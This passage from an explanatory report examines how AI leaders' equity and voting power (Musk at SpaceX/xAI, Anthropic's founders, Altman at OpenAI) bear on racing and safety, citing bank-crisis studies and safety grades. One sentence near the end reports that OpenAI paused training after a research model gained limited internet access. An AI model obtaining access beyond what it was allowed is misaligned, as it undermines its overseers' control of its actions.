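The computing award is a small financial incentive next to what Musk already has. It would add about 6% to the shares in his trusts, and those shares gain value whenever SpaceX does. Both awards reward size, and neither has a condition about the safety of xAI's models. A serious accident could still cost Musk a lot by lowering the share price, but a long delay could do the same.

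The awards matter more for control. Together they carry about 13 billion votes, roughly twice as many as everyone else's Class A shares. Without them, Musk would still have about 78% of the votes after the listing, far more than he needs for control.

### The pension funds' objections

In May 2026, a month before the listing, three officials responsible for public pension money wrote to Musk and two other SpaceX executives (Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, 2026, *Letter to SpaceX re*). They were New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine; New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli; and Marcie Frost, chief executive of CalPERS, California's main public pension fund. They wrote on behalf of funds with more than $1 trillion.

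The critics objected that Musk would have 79% of the votes with 42% of the equity, and that "as a mathematical matter" nobody could fire him without his own vote. As a controlled company, SpaceX could also operate without a majority of independent directors. The critics were working from press reports, but the prospectus released a week later contained every provision they criticized, according to Tully (2026), in *‘It’s crazy’: SpaceX could set records as the least shareholder-friendly public company*.

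Their other complaints were about limits on shareholders' ability to sue. SpaceX requires shareholders to take their claims to binding arbitration, which rules out class actions. The letter's signatories knew of no other major US company that had gone public on those terms. SpaceX had also moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas, where it could bar anyone with less than 3% of its stock from suing directors on the company's behalf. At the expected valuation, 3% was about $45 billion. Tully suggests that only Musk would own enough to sue, and he would normally be the defendant. The prospectus lists one other possibility, funds run by Antonio Gracias that together own about 3.8%, but Gracias is a SpaceX director whom Musk can remove.

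The officials made these complaints as investors defending pensions, and were not asking for safer AI. But under the same provisions, a shareholder who thought xAI was being reckless could not outvote Musk and would have trouble suing him.

Levine said the letter got no answer, and SpaceX did not reply to a request for comment from Bloomberg (2026). The closest thing to a reply is in the prospectus, where SpaceX acknowledges that mandatory arbitration could limit shareholders' claims and make them more expensive. SpaceX defends its takeover protections by saying they push would-be buyers to negotiate with the board, which could get shareholders a better price. That is a reasonable argument for making a hostile bid difficult, but it doesn't explain why shareholders should be unable to remove a chief executive when nobody is trying to buy the company.

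More officials joined the protest in June. The day before SpaceX listed, the Maryland Comptroller's *Comptroller Lierman Joins Coalition of 13 State Financial Officers* (2026) announced another letter, led by the Council of Institutional Investors. SpaceX still listed with Musk in control. Levine told Bloomberg that refusing to own the stock would be "unprecedented for us" and "not simple", and that he planned to press for change as a shareholder. He will have to persuade Musk, because other shareholders do not have enough votes to force a change.

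SpaceX and Tesla, the carmaker Musk also runs, discussed a merger that could have changed his stake in both. *Tesla, SpaceX end talks to combine companies over core disagreement* (Betz, 2026) reported that the talks ended in December 2026 because special committees at the two companies could not agree on a valuation and other key terms. Companies commonly set up such committees when one person is on both sides of a deal, so that someone else negotiates the price. But a decision to release an AI model does not involve a second company, and nothing in SpaceX's charter requires Musk to get a committee's approval for it.

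## Does owning equity make leaders more careful, or make them race?

When an AI company releases a model too early, its owners share the profit, but most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on people who own none of its stock. Critics of leaders' equity therefore expect it to encourage racing, or developing or releasing AI faster than is safe to stay ahead of rivals. Defenders answer that a leader with a fortune in the company has good reason not to risk losing it. An invented example helps show when each side is right.

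### An illustrative release decision

Suppose a company is worth $1.4 trillion and its leader owns $20 billion of the stock, roughly the figures for Anthropic and Dario Amodei at the offer price. The rest of the example is made up. Releasing a model early would add 10% to the company's value but carry a 1% chance of destroying the company and doing $20 trillion of harm to other people.

| | If the release goes well (99%) | If it ends in catastrophe (1%) | Expected result |
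|---|---|---|---|
| Leader with $20 billion of stock | Gains $2 billion | Loses $20 billion | Gains about $1.8 billion |
| The same leader after giving away 80% | Gains $0.4 billion | Loses $4 billion | Gains about $0.36 billion |
| Leader without stock | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Society, including the shareholders | Gains $140 billion | Loses $21.4 trillion | Loses about $75 billion |

The leader with $20 billion of stock expects to gain about $2 billion and lose about $0.2 billion from the early release, so it looks like a good bet to them even though it is a bad one for society. A leader who considered only money would wait only if the chance of catastrophe were above about 9%, while society would be better off waiting if it were above about 0.65%. Equity does make an owner careful about very large risks, but when the risk is between those two figures, it rewards a release that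 is bad for society.

The 9% threshold does not depend on the size of the stake. It is the same for someone who owns the whole company and for a leader who has given away 80%, as Anthropic's founders have pledged to do. Giving away 80% reduces the expected profit but does not turn it into a loss.

The example ignores other motives, such as fear of dying in the catastrophe or concern for its victims, and a smaller stake does leave more room for these. A leader with $20 billion in stock would prefer to wait only if they dreaded the catastrophe as much as losing another $178 billion. After the gift, that figure falls to $36 billion.

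The example also leaves out customers, who might gain far more from the model than the company does. A rival might release an equally dangerous model anyway, in which case waiting would cost the leader money and prevent little harm. Nobody can measure a 1% chance of catastrophe in advance, so a leader who stands to make $2 billion may sincerely believe the risk is lower.

### Bankers who owned a lot of stock

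According to *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010), the idea that managers serve a company better when they share its shareholders' gains and losses goes back to Adam Smith. If the stock market judges a company's future correctly, a reckless decision lowers the share price at once, so a chief executive with a large stake loses money long before any disaster happens.

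Fahlenbrach and Stulz tested this on 95 US banks during the 2008 financial crisis. They calculated how much each chief executive would have gained at the end of 2006 if the bank's shares had risen by 1%. The median was about $500,000. They then compared the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, allowing for differences in size and earlier performance.

The banks whose chief executives had more money at risk lost more, which is the opposite of what we would expect if large stakes had made the bankers careful. When a chief executive's potential gain was one standard deviation larger, or nearly five times as large, the bank's return was 9.6 percentage points lower. This is weak evidence that stock makes people reckless, because the relationship was not statistically significant when Fahlenbrach and Stulz instead used the percentage of the bank that each chief executive owned.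 But bankers with larger stakes did not do better by either measure.

The chief executives did not sell their shares before the crash, and many lost enormous sums. Fahlenbrach and Stulz think the executives took risks they believed shareholders would welcome, and did not expect such bad results. Owning a large stake can't make leaders more careful about a danger they don't foresee.

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, object that counting only these losses ignores what the executives had already taken home. They studied the top five executives at Bear Stearns and the top five at Lehman Brothers from 2000 until both investment banks collapsed in 2008. James Cayne, who ran Bear Stearns for most of that period, received $61 million for shares that had been worth $963 million at their peak. But over the whole period his team collected about $1.4 billion from cash bonuses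 and stock sales, and Lehman's team collected about $1 billion. At the start, the teams' holdings had been worth roughly $800 million and $600 million respectively. Both teams came out ahead, while shareholders who held on to their stock lost most of their money.

Bebchuk and colleagues argue that the executives had a reason to chase short-term results, even if that raised the risk of a large loss later, because they could cash out along the way. They accept that the executives did not foresee the collapse, since anyone who had would have sold everything. *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform* presents the two papers as rival explanations of the crisis, but both count against the idea that a large stake is enough to make a leader careful.

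The comparison with AI is loose because both studies measure losses to investors and executives, not harm to the public. Banks run largely on borrowed money, so their lenders and the government's deposit insurance absorb part of any disaster, much as bystanders would absorb most of an AI catastrophe. The point about cashing out probably applies best to AI, since Anthropic's founders will be free to sell most of their stock within a year of the listing, and some dangers from AI could take much longer to appear.

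### What drives a leader without shares?

A leader who owns no stock can still want power, fame or a place in history. Altman more or less admitted this in his Vanity Fair interview, where he also said that he used to be very motivated by money but that there was no more "stuff" he wanted (summarized in Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). His outside investments also give him a financial interest.

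If that is true, giving him stock might not change his decisions much. The same may apply to any leader who is already rich, because another $2 billion makes little difference to how a billionaire lives.

Critics of equity can reply that a leader with stock may also want power and fame, so owning no stock removes at least one reason to race. But it also removes a reason to hold back. In the example, a leader without stock has no financial interest in the outcome even if the chance of catastrophe is 50%, so a modest desire to be first could be enough to make them race.

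### Votes as protection from investors

Some leaders say they need voting power because shareholders might otherwise interfere with decisions about dangerous technology. Musk wrote on X in January 2024 that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of its votes. He said he wanted enough votes to be influential, but not so many that others could not overturn him. At SpaceX, which now owns xAI, he has more than 80% of the votes, so other shareholders cannot overturn him.

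Anthropic gave its founders extra votes for a similar reason. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the votes were meant to help protect them from outside shareholder pressure.

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales have a theory of such pressure, which they call amoral drift. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by dropping its social commitments. Many small shareholders may dislike the plan, but each knows that their own shares won't decide the outcome, so they sell. Directors who want to keep control anticipate this and drop the commitments themselves. Hart and Zingales suggest dual-class stock as one defense, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025.

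But the same votes also protect a leader who wants to cut corners when investors would prefer caution. Investors could easily have that preference. A pension fund that owns shares across the whole economy would bear some of the $20 trillion of harm in the example, so it might want the model held back even if the founder did not. Fried and Reiter make a related complaint, summarized in Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026), that investors supply the capital but do not have the final say over how managers balance profit and mission.

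Extra votes also don't reduce the pressure from competitors. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems. Founders who believe that have a reason to hurry even if shareholders don't push them.

### The staff revolt at OpenAI

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people. Both limited the power of ordinary shareholders but gave valuable stakes to their employees and to the technology companies that supply their computing power. These "superstakeholders", as the chapter calls them, profit from growth as shareholders do, but they can also badly damage the company by withdrawing their labor or computing power.

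Its main example is the revolt that brought Altman back in November 2023. OpenAI's employees had had few chances to cash in their equity, and a sale of their shares to outside investors was planned. After the board fired Altman, investors began to pull out of the sale and considered valuing the equity at zero. Employees threatened to resign en masse, Microsoft assured them all of jobs, and the board gave in. Most of the directors who had fired Altman then left. The share sale closed in February 2024 at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, nearly three times its valuation a year earlier.

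So the employees had a strong financial reason to want Altman back, but that may not be why they acted. They may have been loyal to him or alarmed by the unexpected decision. The chapter presents the financial explanation as speculation. Still, the episode shows that staff with plenty of equity can force a board to back down even when the chief executive has none.

Companies could tie stock awards to safety, so that employees would receive fewer shares after an accident. The Harvard chapter identifies two problems with this. First, a board that has lost interest in the mission might rate safety too generously, so the chapter suggests using an outside referee instead, modeled on Anthropic's trust. Second, such awards tend to pay out after three years, which is too soon to reflect a danger that takes decades to emerge.

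Another proposal is to pay staff more in cash and less in stock, using money raised by selling debt that would turn into stock if the founders abandoned the mission. That would shrink everyone else's share. The obstacle is finding enough investors to buy the debt.

### Dropped pledges and actual pauses

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety rules, by dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, criticized the company for this just before its shares began trading. The center also accused Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while pitching it to investors as a core advantage, and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

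*The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the center organized, calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". More than 1,000 people had signed it by November 24, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. One signatory is Hart, who helped develop the theory of amoral drift. Another, Igor Babuschkin, is not disinterested, since he co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

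Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own because it believes slowing down works only if the whole industry does it. He thinks the company is also playing down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal business.

The statement does not mention the founders' wealth. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, described the danger as a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". If he is right, founders who gave away all their stock might behave much the same way.

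Pressure from public shareholders cannot explain the change either, because Anthropic had no public shareholders in February. The trust also did not prevent the change, although by the Harvard chapter's calculation from the charter, the trustees would be entitled to elect most of the board by 2025 at the latest.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Altman owns almost none of OpenAI, and Hassabis is a salaried employee of Alphabet. Since the companies all weakened their pledges even though their leaders' stakes differ so much, competition is a likelier cause than any one leader's stake. Employees' equity is another possible cause, since staff at all these companies own stock.

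OpenAI has nevertheless paused training in practice. In August 2026 it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

Altman's lack of shares may have made these pauses easier, which would fit the argument against equity. But Brockman and the rest of the staff had a great deal of stock, and OpenAI paused anyway. Both pauses were also short, and the second followed an incident that would have been hard to ignore, so they were a much easier test than holding back a profitable model for a year would be.

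### Safety grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, publishes grades for leading developers twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to June 3.

| Company | What its leader owns | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
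| Anthropic | About 1.4% of the company, as does each of the other co-founders | C+ (2.66) | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | No direct equity | C (2.28) | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | An undisclosed amount of Alphabet stock | C (2.01) | C- | D |
| xAI | About 40% of SpaceX | F (0.65) | F | F |

Both the best and the worst of these grades went to companies whose leaders have billions of dollars at stake, so the grades don't easily fit a simple rule that equity makes leaders either careful or reckless. Leaders' voting power fits the grades a little better, because Musk is the hardest of the four leaders to remove and xAI has the lowest grade. But the evidence for the grades predates the special share that gave Anthropic's founders their majority, so it can't show whether that kind of protection is harmful.

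Several of the reviewers' criticisms concern who can stop a leader. They urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives, and they found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

The grades average expert opinions, and each reviewer could weight the indicators as they saw fit. Companies also score higher for publishing information, which is not the same as being safe. Favoritism toward Anthropic seems unlikely, because the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, later signed the statement against the company.

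Even perfectly accurate grades could not isolate the effect of equity, because the four companies differ in too many other ways. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic with safety as its stated purpose. Google DeepMind has a rich parent company that can pay for its research. xAI started years after the others and had to catch up. Musk has both the largest stake and the most votes, so nobody can separate the effects of ownership and voting power in his case. Any of these differences could contribute to the ranking in the table.

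Attitudes to safety may also affect who owns what. OpenAI required most of its nonprofit's directors to have no financial interest because its founders already distrusted the profit motive. Someone who agrees to run a company without stock may differ in character from someone who asks for half of it, and that difference could shape their safety decisions whatever they own.
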